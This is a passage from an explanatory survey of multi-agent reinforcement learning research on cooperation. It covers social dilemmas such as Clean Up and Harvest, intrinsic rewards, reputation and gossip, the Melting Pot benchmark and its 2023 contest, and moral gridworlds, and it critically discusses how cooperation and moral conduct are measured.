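| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 136 | 292 | **328** | 342 |
| Clean Up | 1,260 | **1,780** | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | **727** | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 342 | **415** | 410 | 398 |
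| Gift Refinement | 184 | 299 | 342 | **505** |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 233 | **260** | 226 | 227 |

A little sharing was enough in Coop Mining, where two miners who mine gold together are rewarded immediately. It had almost no effect in the open orchard, since self-interested agents there already scored 67. Restraint was easier to produce where walls divided the apples between rooms. An intrinsic reward that works in one world may therefore be much too weak in another.

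The most surprising results came from Clean Up, where self-interested agents earned nothing and even slight sharing raised the total to 1,260, perhaps because a cleaner then gains from every apple that anyone eats and need not reach the orchard first. But agents with a common reward earned little more than half the best total. Guo and colleagues suggest that a common reward makes it hard for the algorithm to determine whose actions earned it, and that it also lets an agent do nothing and be rewarded for the work of others.

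Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied how agents divided the work in Cleanup. They trained six agents in three teams of two. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of its own reward, its team's average and the whole group's average. When only the group's average counted, typically four agents cleaned the river and two picked apples, which was too many cleaners. When agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the group's average, two cleaned and four picked, and the average reward per agent rose from 230 to 306.

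Sharing reward with a single teammate worked nearly as well. Each agent put a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on its team's, so it had no stake in the other two teams, yet the average was 299. In two of the teams, one member stayed at the river to clean it and was rewarded through its partner. This weakens the idea that agents need a stake in the whole group's reward before they will provide something for the group.

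Reward exchange can represent a motive or a contract. Under a contract, a full-time cleaner receives part of the harvest. If the exchange only describes what the agent cares about, the cleaner finishes the episode with no apples. The rewards used for training are the same in both cases, but measures of fairness differ. Radke and colleagues calculated equality after sharing, so groups with a fully shared reward scored a perfect 1 by definition, even though two of the six agents picked most of the apples.

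### Rewards based on ethical theories

Designers can base rewards on several competing philosophical accounts of what makes an action right. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) distinguish agents that value good consequences from agents that follow norms. They also distinguish morality based on society's norms from morality based on an agent's own virtues, and allow an agent to combine several virtues. They study pairs of learning agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Volunteer's Dilemma.

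Simple versions of these rewards show how much the choice of theory matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table from the first section, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

- **Utilitarian.** The agent's reward is the sum of both payoffs. Mutual cooperation is worth 6, a mixed outcome 4 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating adds 2 whatever the other player does.
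- **Norm-based.** The agent loses 2 if it defects against a cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator is now worth only 2, less than the 3 for cooperating, but defecting against a defector is still better than being exploited. The norm has turned the game into a Stag Hunt.
- **Equality as a virtue.** The agent's reward depends on how equal the payoffs are. Mutual defection is then as good as mutual cooperation.
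- **Kindness as a virtue.** The agent receives a bonus for cooperating. Any bonus above 1 makes it cooperate with everyone.

Two utilitarians cooperate with each other, and so do two kind agents. The agents differ when they meet a self-interested partner, which always defects. The utilitarian and the kind agent keep cooperating and get 0 each round while the partner gets 4. The norm-based agent defects in return, and both get 1. The first two agents look more generous, but the norm-based one is harder to exploit. One weakness is that two norm-based agents that begin by defecting have no reason to stop.

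These rewards also require different information. The utilitarian reward depends on what the other player earned, while the norm-based reward depends only on what the other player did, which is usually easier to observe. In a gridworld, however, researchers first have to decide which sequences of steps count as defecting. In Harvest, that would mean a rule about which apples an agent may eat and when.

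### Reputation

An agent can also care about its standing with others. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, an earlier account of the Clean Up experiment with 120 human players, give the intrinsic reward that their artificial agents used:

intrinsic reward = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much waste the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The researchers drew α from the range 2.4 to 3.0 and β from 0.16 to 0.20, so the penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount. If five agents have cleaned 10, 5, 5, 0 and 0 cells, the average is 4. With α at 2.7 and β at 0.18, the penalty is 10.8 for an agent that cleaned nothing and about 1.1 for the one that cleaned 10 cells.

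This reward encourages each agent to keep up with the group's average amount of cleaning. If nobody cleans, everyone matches the average and nobody receives a penalty, so the group still needs some other reason to start cleaning, such as the apples.

Both people and agents cleaned more and took turns more because they were identifiable, and groups that took turns more also tended to earn more. The similarity between people and agents is good evidence that a concern for reputation could produce this pattern in people. It doesn't prove that reputation was the cause, because people who can recognize each other can also retaliate, return favors or coordinate better.

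*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a reputation mechanism alone does not lead learning agents to cooperate, but that it can when combined with intrinsic rewards. In principle, a selfish agent might learn to protect its reputation because others will treat it better later, but it has to discover this connection while the others are still learning to treat reputable agents differently.

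### Gossip and punishment

Punishment poses a similar problem, because the punisher alone loses reward by issuing a fine but gets only a share of the apples the fine saves. Each agent would therefore prefer that someone else do the punishing. In McKee and colleagues' study of social value orientation, populations of agents with only selfish motives fined one another so often early in training that their returns were negative. They quickly learned to stop fining, but they did not learn to clean or to harvest sustainably.

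In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) tried to direct punishment with a reputation system. Each agent rates the agents it sees from −1 to 1 and can average its ratings with those of nearby agents. The software then averages everyone's ratings of an agent's recent conduct and adds the result to that agent's reward at every step.

In Harvest, the opinions follow rules that the researchers wrote:

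- An agent that eats one of the last two apples in an observer's view loses standing with that observer. An agent next to such an apple that leaves it gains standing.
- If an observer sees no apples at all, every agent in its view loses standing.
- An agent that fires the time-out beam at an agent in good standing loses standing. Firing at one in bad standing carries no penalty.

Ten agents trained without reputation collected about 67 apples each at their peak, then declined to about 50 as they learned to deplete the orchard. With reputation, they collected more than 110, spread their harvest over more of the episode and put each other in time-out less often. Each result is an average over ten runs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 players, agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while agents without them defected.

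The agents had to learn to earn good opinions, but the size of the reputation reward makes these results less surprising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent always gained 1 point per round by defecting, but lost 2 by going from the best reputation to the worst. In Harvest, a perfect reputation was worth as much as eating an apple at every step, and agents ate far less often than that.

Gossip contributed less than reputation did. Even agents that shared no opinions collected more than 110 apples each, more than twice as many as agents without reputation. However, their opinions were not fully private, because the software still combined them all into the score that entered an agent's reward. Spreading opinions more widely raised the harvest further and made sustainable harvesting more consistent across runs.

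Wider gossip also helped agents direct time-outs at those with bad reputations, most consistently when everyone shared opinions with everyone. But equality fell in that case. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation was then a target everywhere and had little chance to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit without the loss of equality.

All these agents gossiped truthfully because the software passed on their actual opinions. An agent that could choose what to report might praise itself, or blame a competitor to get the competitor removed from the orchard. Attacking an agent with a bad reputation also carries no penalty, so agents could use false gossip to exploit others.

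Jaques and colleagues also rewarded an agent for actions that changed what others were likely to do, without any reference to fairness or reputation. This raised the group's total reward in both Cleanup and Harvest. In one recording, an influential agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so its movement signaled to others that there was food outside their view. However, the reward does not require influence to be helpful, and the researchers acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways.

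### Has the cooperation emerged?

The designers of these experiments gave the agents their motive to cooperate. With a fully shared reward, an agent does best by increasing the group's total, so it is unsurprising that it tries to. None of these experiments shows that selfish learners come to care about others, and Hughes and colleagues leave open whether inequity aversion could itself evolve among learning agents.

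Agents with a shared reward still had to work out who would clean, how many cleaners the group needed and when they should go to the river. Radke and colleagues never told their agents to form a group of two cleaners and four pickers, and an agent that cleaned in one run could be a picker in another. Hughes and colleagues' formula contains no instruction to punish, yet envious agents learned to police the orchard. Sometimes the result went against the motive, as when a few agents in groups of complete altruists took most of the apples.

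How much of the agents' moral behavior is emergent depends on what the reward is based on. Inequity aversion, social value orientation and reward exchange depend only on who earned what, so the agents had to discover cleaning and restraint themselves. The reputation reward in Clean Up depends directly on cleaning, so the designers had already decided what counts as a contribution, and turn-taking is what emerged. The rules in *Gossip Agents* even specify which apples to leave and whom an agent may attack without losing standing. Restraint there is mostly obedience to a norm the researchers supplied, and the more interesting findings are about how the reach of gossip affects punishment and equality.

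Designers also influence the result, less visibly, when they tune the strength of a motive. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values for envy and guilt and reported the strongest results. McKee and colleagues chose the weight on social value orientation by looking for the highest group return, which led them to use 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. Such tuning is a reasonable way to learn whether a motive can produce cooperation at all, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether agents with a fixed version of that motive would cooperate in a world it wasn't tuned for. A researcher could test this by choosing the weights in one world and then training new agents in another with the same weights.

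## Testing with unfamiliar partners

Most of the agents described so far played only with the partners they had trained with, which researchers call self-play. Agents that behave well in self-play may have learned habits that depend on those partners. For example, a group can keep its river clean because one agent always cleans it while the others wait, but this may stop working when a stranger replaces the cleaner.

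Agents can also unlearn a useful response when their partners never give them reason to use it. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that rewarded its agents in Allelopathic Harvest for planting red berries and for removing players that planted other colors. In self-play, all the agents came to plant red, so they had nobody to remove and unlearned the response. The team then filled half the places, and later three-quarters, with agents that acted at random, so that some players kept planting other colors.

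Harmless conventions also cause trouble with unfamiliar partners. In Pure Coordination, a Melting Pot world with three equally good colors, two players that meet earn a reward if they have collected the same color. In experiments from 2021, one group of agents earned 4.4 each when playing together. When one of them joined seven strangers that all collected the same color, it earned 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6, depending on the color. Agents that had trained with those strangers earned between 3.2 and 3.7, so the newcomer could have done much better by watching what the others collected.

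### How Melting Pot works

Leibo and colleagues summarize Melting Pot's design as "substrate + background population = scenario." The substrate is the physical environment, such as the map and rules of Clean Up. The background population consists of agents that the designers train in advance and use only for testing. The agents being tested are called the focal population. Researchers can train focal agents on the substrate by any method, so the substrate is familiar by the time of the test. The focal agents first meet the background agents in the test, however, and cannot learn during it.

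To create a background agent, the designers usually reward it for particular events, such as clearing waste, instead of for scoring points in the game. For more complicated behavior, they train an agent to follow several simple goals and write a short script that switches between them. They used this method to make an agent that cleans only while others are cleaning. They then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that does not behave as intended.

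In resident scenarios, focal agents outnumber background agents, which tests whether the group keeps cooperating with a few outsiders present. In visitor scenarios, focal agents are the minority and have to adapt to the majority's habits. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each.

In a universalization test, the software picks one focal policy and gives it to every player, so there are no background agents. A free-riding policy that waits for others to clean will fail, and so will an altruistic one that cleans and never eats.

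The main score is the focal per-capita return:

focal per-capita return = total return of the focal agents / number of focal agents

The background agents' returns do not count. Since some worlds pay far more points than others, Leibo and colleagues also convert each return R to a normalized score:

score = (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest returns that any type of agent achieved in the scenario. For reference, the comparison includes random agents, which are expected to set R_low, and "exploiters", which train directly in the test scenario to increase their own individual returns and are expected to set R_high.

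### Clean Up with three free riders

One resident scenario in Clean Up puts four focal agents with three background agents that eat apples and never clean.

1. Seven agents train together in Clean Up for a billion steps. In the selfish version each learns from its own reward, and in the prosocial version they share rewards.
2. The software fills four places by drawing from these seven agents. It makes each draw independently, so one agent may fill two places while another is absent.
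3. Three free riders take the remaining places, and the seven play for 1,000 steps.
4. The software averages the four focal returns. If the focal agents collect 40, 30, 20 and 10 apples, the result is 25, even if each free rider collects 100.
5. The researchers average this result over many episodes and normalize it.

The independent draws in step 2 also test whether agents rely on one particular partner. If a single agent had done all the cleaning during training, it would be missing from (6/7)⁴, or 54%, of the test groups. Leibo and colleagues intended this. Agents can still divide the work in Melting Pot, but they have to decide during the episode who does what.

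The selfish agents all scored 0.0, whichever of three learning algorithms had trained them. The prosocial agents averaged 3.5 apples when trained with A3C, 18.7 with OPRE and 28.4 with V-MPO. Normalizing between the worst return, 0, and the best, 28.4, turns these averages into scores of 0.12, 0.66 and 1. The V-MPO agents got the top score even though they collected far fewer apples than in self-play, where they averaged 188.6 each. The drop has at least two causes, the free riders and the random draw of agents, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

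The exploiters also scored 0.0, although they had trained with these same strangers for up to a billion steps. Each learned only from the apples it collected, so the four faced the usual dilemma among themselves, with three permanent free riders taking part of whatever a cleaner produced. The exploiters excelled where background agents did the cleaning. When visiting four altruists, they collected 722.6 apples each, nearly twice as many as any other agents. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards would give a better upper reference in worlds that require cooperation.

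### What the 2021 experiments found

The first release of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues trained selfish agents with three algorithms (V-MPO, OPRE and A3C) in every substrate, and prosocial agents wherever the game was not purely competitive. V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences in score are not reliable.

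The table shows focal per-capita returns for V-MPO in three dilemmas.

| World and company | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: self-play | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up: four altruists | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Clean Up: three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Clean Up: copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, self-play | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, two aggressive overharvesters | 16.2 | 24.5 |
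| Commons Harvest: Open, six aggressive overharvesters | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, copies of one agent | 16.3 | 65.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, self-play | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, seven unconditional cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, copies of one agent | 7.2 | 18.3 |

In the orchard, selfish agents earned about 16 whatever partners they had, roughly half of what a group of random agents earned (30.0). Prosocial agents earned four times as much as selfish ones in self-play. Replacing two of the sixteen players with outsiders removed most of that advantage, and with six outsiders the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. The prosocial agents' success depended on the other players' restraint, and they could not protect the orchard from agents that did not hold back.

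The universalization test makes every player a copy of the same agent. Copies of one prosocial agent did as well in the orchard as the original group, because restraint does not require anyone to play a special role. But in Clean Up, copies earned 13.5, compared with 188.6 for the original group, which suggests that the group had relied on a division of labor. Agents that cope with strangers can still fail this test. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where players have to keep two linked sets of reactions going, selfish OPRE agents earned 237.9 in self-play, between 138 and 178 with strangers, and 1.5 as copies of one agent. A low universalization score can therefore reflect specialization as well as selfishness.

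Prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones overall. Shared rewards make learning harder in some worlds, but Leibo and colleagues also blame overfitting, in which agents adapt so closely to their training partners that they do badly with others. Prosocial agents met only cooperators in self-play, so they learned only to cooperate, and defectors could exploit them.

The word "exploit" fits the Prisoner's Dilemma but not Stag Hunt, one of the paper's own examples. In Stag Hunt, a hare hunter gets 2 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing from a partner that hunts stag. Selfish and prosocial A3C agents earned similar amounts in self-play in this game, 29.8 and 26.0. With unfamiliar partners that always hunted hare, the selfish agents earned 28.6 and the prosocial agents 6.6. The prosocial agents probably just failed to adapt, which needs a different remedy from teaching agents to resist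 exploitation.

Clean Up was the clearest exception to the pattern. Leibo and colleagues report that only prosocial agents learned policies that were significantly better than random in this game. That holds when focal agents had to do their own cleaning, but when altruists cleaned for them, selfish OPRE agents collected 330.6 apples each, compared with 290.7 for prosocial OPRE agents.

### Melting Pot 2.0

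The second release, by Agapiou and colleagues, has more than twice as many substrates as the first. It also lets players in the same game have different roles, such as preferring red or green berries. The researchers trained each algorithm three times per substrate, and the ranking changed. A3C, renamed ACB, came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last.

Melting Pot 2.0 attributes the change in ranking mainly to PopArt, a component that adjusts for the very different sizes of rewards. In 2021 only V-MPO had it, and in 2022 all three algorithms did. The original ranking may therefore have had little to do with how well each algorithm teaches agents to deal with strangers. In both years, prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones on average but better in Clean Up. In 2022 they also did best in two of the three Harvest worlds and in Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish agents had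 mostly done better among strangers in 2021.

Scores from the two releases are not directly comparable, even for scenarios with the same name. In the first release, a "reciprocator" in Clean Up cleaned if at least one other player was cleaning, and a "suspicious" reciprocator cleaned if at least two were. The second release raised these thresholds to two and three, so more members of a focal group have to clean before the group gets any help.

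Normalized scores can also mislead, so raw returns should accompany them. Agapiou and colleagues list scenarios in seven groups of worlds where exploiters did no better than random agents, including Clean Up with free riders. Exploiters set the top of the scale, so in these scenarios it is too low and the tested agents look better than they are. In Coins, random agents do so badly that other agents can score well without cooperating. Suppose random agents earn −100, agents that take every coin earn 0 and the best agents earn 10. On a scale from random to best, the agents that take every coin score 100/110, or 0.91. Roughly this happened in the tests, where scores in Coins looked strong but the researchers watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

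### The 2023 contest

Anyone can download Melting Pot's scenarios, so a researcher could tune agents to them, deliberately or not. The 2023 contest avoided this by testing entries on 51 new, hidden scenarios in four worlds: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory: Rooms and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena. Teams could develop their agents on 22 public scenarios. They could then test on 12 of the hidden scenarios for ten days and see their scores, but not the background agents. For the final, each team chose up to three submissions, and the organizers ran most of them for 80 episodes per scenario.

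Unlike in the original papers, a score of 1 meant matching the best baseline from Melting Pot 2.0, so entries could score higher, and eight of the 23 teams in the final did. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed 26 submissions and estimated their average score at about 1.20. A team could have several submissions in that average, so it is a weaker guide to how the typical team did than the count of eight.

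The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of training its agents. Much of the code was for telling focal agents apart from background agents.

In Territory: Rooms, every focal agent began with the same sequence of turns and shots, so a neighbor that did not perform it had to be a stranger. The focal agents then claimed walls, broke into other areas from step 70, and tried to shoot any background agent they could reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, focal agents preferred to collect defection tokens.

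Their approach to Clean Up was more cooperative. The focal agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others harvested. The cleaners left to eat if they had seen no waste for 20 steps or enough other players were in the water. This is a sensible answer to the problem of independent draws, since identical agents could divide the roles during the episode. But other entries used similar line-ups to take advantage of strangers. In one recorded episode, focal agents recognized each other this way, started cleaning so that a reciprocating background agent would join in, and then left it to clean while they ate.

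The organizers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The ranking was unsatisfactory by that standard because teams whose focal agents earned a lot often left the background agents with little. The problem was worst among entries with handwritten rules. In a video from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the land peacefully. Trivedi and colleagues admit that they had not planned for handwritten policies that treated focal and background agents differently. The top two teams had also done very well in some worlds and badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues recommend using several measures of welfare, ranking teams separately in each world, and making the final scenarios less similar to the public ones.

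Tešić and colleagues tried to infer each entry's abilities from its scores. Contest researchers had tagged each scenario with the kinds of cooperation it called for, and the analysis kept seven tags, including reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following. For each entry, the model estimates an ability θ for every tag and a single "base chance" ρ. It predicts the entry's score on a scenario by multiplying seven numbers, one per tag, using that tag's θ if it is present and ρ if it is absent. For a scenario with one tag, the predicted score is θ × ρ⁶.

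High-scoring entries had high values of ρ, and the researchers conclude from this that top teams may have done best where cooperation was unnecessary. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most tags are absent from most scenarios. ρ therefore appears many times in nearly every prediction and will be high for almost any entry that scores well. More informatively, some low-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities in reciprocity and convention following than some high-scoring ones, though the researchers acknowledge that these estimates rest on few scenarios. The winner's published rules are better evidence that an entry could win without treating strangers well.

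### Training with more varied partners

If agents fit their habits to their training partners, one remedy is to train them with a greater variety of partners. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes several ways to do this. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with partners saved at different stages of learning, so it practices with both beginners and experts. Other-Play uses the symmetries of a game to discourage arbitrary conventions. In Pure Coordination, for example, one could shuffle the names of the colors between partners, so that "always collect red" no longer helps them coordinate.

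The variety of partners can also determine whether agents learn to cooperate at all. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a mixture of other learners and simple fixed strategies. These agents came to cooperate, while agents that trained only with one other learner ended up defecting.

The paper traces this cooperation to three steps. First, agents that face many strategies learn to identify their partner's strategy within an episode and respond profitably. Second, this makes them open to extortion, because a partner can behave so that their most profitable response is to give in. Third, when two agents that have learned to extort play each other, each pushes the other toward cooperation. The result concerns two players choosing between two moves, so it is only a reason to try the method in worlds like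 Clean Up, where agents also have to learn how to clean.

Contest teams that added other agents to training had mixed results. In Clean Up, one team's agents had picked up bad habits while training without competitors, and they performed better after the team added a selfish player. Another team trained with background agents from the public scenarios and saw no significant benefit, although technical difficulties had also slowed its training.

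### Recent results

The contest is still the best source of comparable scores, because later papers tend to use a few worlds and their own rules. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports strong results in four Melting Pot worlds but leaves out the test scenarios, so its results don't show how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five games, including Clean Up, and tests them on a sixth, so both the game and the partners are unfamiliar. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) is closer to Melting Pot's approach. Its agents estimate what an unfamiliar partner is trying to do and what is happening outside their own view, and its method had the highest average performance of those compared. However, the tests included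 only one Melting Pot world, along with two cooking games in which partners share a goal.

*Molten Pot*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses a different difficulty. Agents in Melting Pot can practice for a billion steps, which is impossible where mistakes affect real people. *Molten Pot* therefore tests offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of other agents' play and cannot try anything out. It covers five Melting Pot substrates and 47 scenarios, with about a terabyte of recordings, and has three settings:

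- The agent learns from recordings of one scenario and plays in that scenario, with the same kind of partners.
- The agent learns from all the scenarios of a substrate together, and nobody tells it which partners it is facing.
- The agent learns from some scenarios and plays in others, chosen so that one particular feature of the company is new.

Only the third setting tests how agents behave with strangers. Comparing it with the first helps show whether an agent fails because its partners are unfamiliar or because recordings are hard to learn from. All four algorithms tested had clear limitations. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), which announced a talk on the project, existing algorithms can earn high returns but often fail when roles change or when reciprocators demand more before they cooperate. For instance, a focal group that has learned from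 recordings to send two cleaners to the river might get no help from a reciprocator that waits for three.

### Who else benefits?

A high focal return shows that agents can do well for themselves among strangers, but not that the strangers benefit, and in some scenarios exploitation is the best way to score. One Prisoner's Dilemma scenario puts a focal agent among seven unconditional cooperators, and according to its description, a rational visitor should exploit them. With the payoffs from the first section, defecting raises the focal agent's score from 3 to 4 and lowers its partner's from 3 to 0, so the pair's total falls by 2. In another scenario, from Melting Pot 2.0, focal agents visit a group of suspicious reciprocators in Clean Up. Once the reciprocators are cleaning, they keep each other cleaning, and the focal agents can safely stop contributing.

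Leibo and colleagues chose the focal return because they wanted one clear measure for all their worlds. The total return of all players was unsuitable because it is always zero in purely competitive games. They also proposed two secondary measures, the average return of the background agents and how equally that return is spread among them. They calculated both for scenarios in which focal agents did not outnumber background agents, leaving out the competitive worlds.

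The prosocial agents looked much better by these measures. Background agents earned more on average with them than with selfish agents, and their returns were usually at least as equal. The exceptions were the Chemistry and cooking worlds, where prosocial agents had not learned to do the tasks and so made poor partners. In Chicken, prosocial agents greatly increased the background agents' returns but made them slightly less equal, probably because not every background agent found a prosocial agent to exploit.

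A study of moral behavior should report the background agents' return alongside the focal agents' return, and compare it with a baseline. If background agents earn 20 each when playing with the focal agents, the focal agents may have helped or harmed them, depending on what they would have earned otherwise. A researcher can find out by running the same scenario with random agents, or more background agents, in place of the focal agents. A high background return doesn't prove good judgment, because an agent that lets everyone exploit it will also produce one.

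### Choosing the strangers

The evaluation of a set of agents depends heavily on which partners the designers choose. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish A3C agents outscored prosocial ones in five of the six scenarios with unfamiliar partners. When every player was a copy of the same agent, the prosocial agents earned 19.1 and the selfish ones 7.1. A researcher could recommend either kind, depending on which tests they averaged.

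Small changes to the background agents can matter as much. Two of these scenarios used "grim" reciprocators, which cooperate until a partner defects and then defect against everyone for the rest of the episode. A visiting selfish A3C agent earned 52.3 when they tolerated one defection before retaliating and 32.9 when they tolerated none. The rules of the world also affect scores. In the 2021 version, the player that earned less from an encounter left the game for 200 steps, so a defector that met a cooperator could keep playing while the cooperator sat out. This may explain some of the large advantage that selfish agents had among cooperators.

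An average over scenarios is useful for comparing algorithms, but it hides these differences. For studying conduct, it is more informative to report results separately for each type of partner: unconditional cooperators, reciprocators, free riders and aggressors. An agent that cooperates with the first two and protects itself from the others behaves very differently from one that defects against everybody, even if their averages are similar.

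Melting Pot's background agents are also simpler than most strangers an agent would meet outside a laboratory. Their policies are fixed, so they cannot learn in one episode that a newcomer is untrustworthy and avoid it in the next. None of them are people. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* treats coordination with independently trained agents, with models of human players, and with actual players as separate tests, and an agent that passes the first may fail the other two.

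## Testing the reason behind good conduct

An agent that cleans the river for a group of strangers may have learned to value their rewards or to expect apples, or it may just be repeating a routine from training. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to change the circumstances, for example by making the work harder or removing the agents that benefit, and see whether the agent keeps cleaning.

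### Morality as learned valuation

In 2020 the philosopher Julia Haas proposed moral gridworlds, simulated worlds in which agents learn to value and respond to moral considerations. Haas's abstract *Passing the Moral Turing Test* gives the example of an agent that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing, drawn from the Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment in behavioral economics. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject small offers, although accepting would leave them better off.

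The proposal depends on a view of the human mind summarized in *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, an article from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Haas argues that besides reasoning and feeling, the mind constantly assigns value to things, and that these values influence even where people look. People can value not only food but also equality or justice. If human morality depends on this process, an artificial agent that learns values from rewards might be able to acquire something similar.

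The best argument for this approach is that we can't tell what an agent values just from how it learned its values. Children learn partly from praise and scolding, but we don't conclude that an honest adult is only looking for praise. Heyes (2019) notes in *Is morality a gadget?* that research on human moral learning already considers reinforcement learning as one possible mechanism. If people acquire some of their moral values this way, training by reward cannot in itself disqualify an agent from having moral values.

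A high reward, or even a fair offer, is poor evidence that an agent has learned to value fairness. Suppose a proposer divides 10 coins and keeps its share only if the responder accepts the offer. Responders always accept 5 coins and accept 2 coins half the time. A proposer that offers 5 keeps 5, while one that offers 2 keeps 8 half the time, or 4 on average. Given these two options, a proposer interested only in money will split the coins equally. If the responder can no longer refuse, the same proposer does best by keeping all 10.

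Adding fairness to the reward does not remove the problem. If a proposer loses 3 points for a low offer, the penalty could represent concern for the responder or a fine, and the learning algorithm receives the same number either way. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) makes a similar point about a package-delivery task, where a single reward would mix moral and instrumental value. Using a separate reward for each lets a researcher see how much of one the agent gives up for the other. However, the agent still has to choose one action, so the designer usually combines the two rewards with weights. A large enough weight can guarantee that the best policy is also the most moral one by the designer's definition, but that policy then reflects the designer's values.

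### Scoring conduct separately from reward

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 gridworld problems, mostly variations on the trolley problem, in which a single learning agent can intervene to change who gets hurt. The task reward is +100 for reaching a goal, −1 per step and −100 if the agent is harmed. Harm to others affects only a separate moral score.

The score depends on a ranked list of norms. In one problem, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever diverts it and kills three, while pushing a bystander onto the track kills only the bystander. With two norms, the higher-ranked one gets a weight of 200 and the other a weight of 1. The formula gives these scores for the three choices:

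| Choice | "Avoid personal harm" ranked first | "Minimize deaths" ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die scores almost as well as one that saves two of them. A nearly perfect score may therefore mean only that the agent did not push anyone.

Rosen and colleagues report detailed results for 14 combinations of problem and ranking. Agents trained with the moral cost subtracted from their reward scored highest in all 14, as expected, because the cost and the score come from the same norms. Agents trained on the task reward alone did worse than random agents in 12. In one problem, the task-reward agents scored 0.192 and random agents scored 0.955. Since random agents can score well without any moral motive, researchers need a random baseline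 here as much as in Harvest.

These problems separate doing the task from doing it acceptably. But an agent that obeys the norms may only be avoiding the penalty for breaking them, and the score does not show whether it would still obey them if doing so meant giving up more reward.

### A tall agent and a short agent

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* describes an experiment that varies how much an agent must give up to help another. Its world is modeled on studies in which toddlers put aside a toy to fetch something for an adult.

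Two agents share a map with red and yellow fruit on trees and shrubs. The tall agent can reach all the fruit and digest both colors, but it cannot tell the colors apart. The short agent can pick only from shrubs, and each attempt succeeds 30% of the time. It can digest only yellow fruit, and it cannot tell trees from shrubs. The tall agent can therefore feed itself, while the short agent needs help and has to show which fruit it wants by trying to pick it.

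The researchers counted an act of helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent then picked it up and ate it.

A desert separated yellow fruit at the top of the map from red fruit at the bottom. Nothing grows in the desert, so a tall agent that leaves the red fruit to help loses eating time while crossing it. The researchers varied this loss by making the desert wider or narrower.

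In training, the desert was 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 squares wide. In testing, it was 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. Every test width except 0 was new to the agents, and the last three were larger than any in training. The agents' networks had a memory, and the researchers stopped all learning before the tests. The agents could therefore adjust to a new desert only by using what they had observed during the episode.

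The tall agent's reward included the guilt penalty from the work on inequity aversion, but not the envy penalty. The smoothed rewards in the guilt penalty faded by 2.5% per step. The researchers trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with guilt weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The short agents learned only from their own rewards.

The agents helped less as the desert grew. Agent A consistently helped more than agent B, and agent C gave no help once the desert got larger. This order matches the strength of the guilt penalty, so the test detected a difference the researchers had built in. This is a useful check on the method, because a test that failed to separate these agents would be unlikely to detect subtler differences. But the comparison used only one tall agent at each setting, so some of the gap could be variation between training runs.

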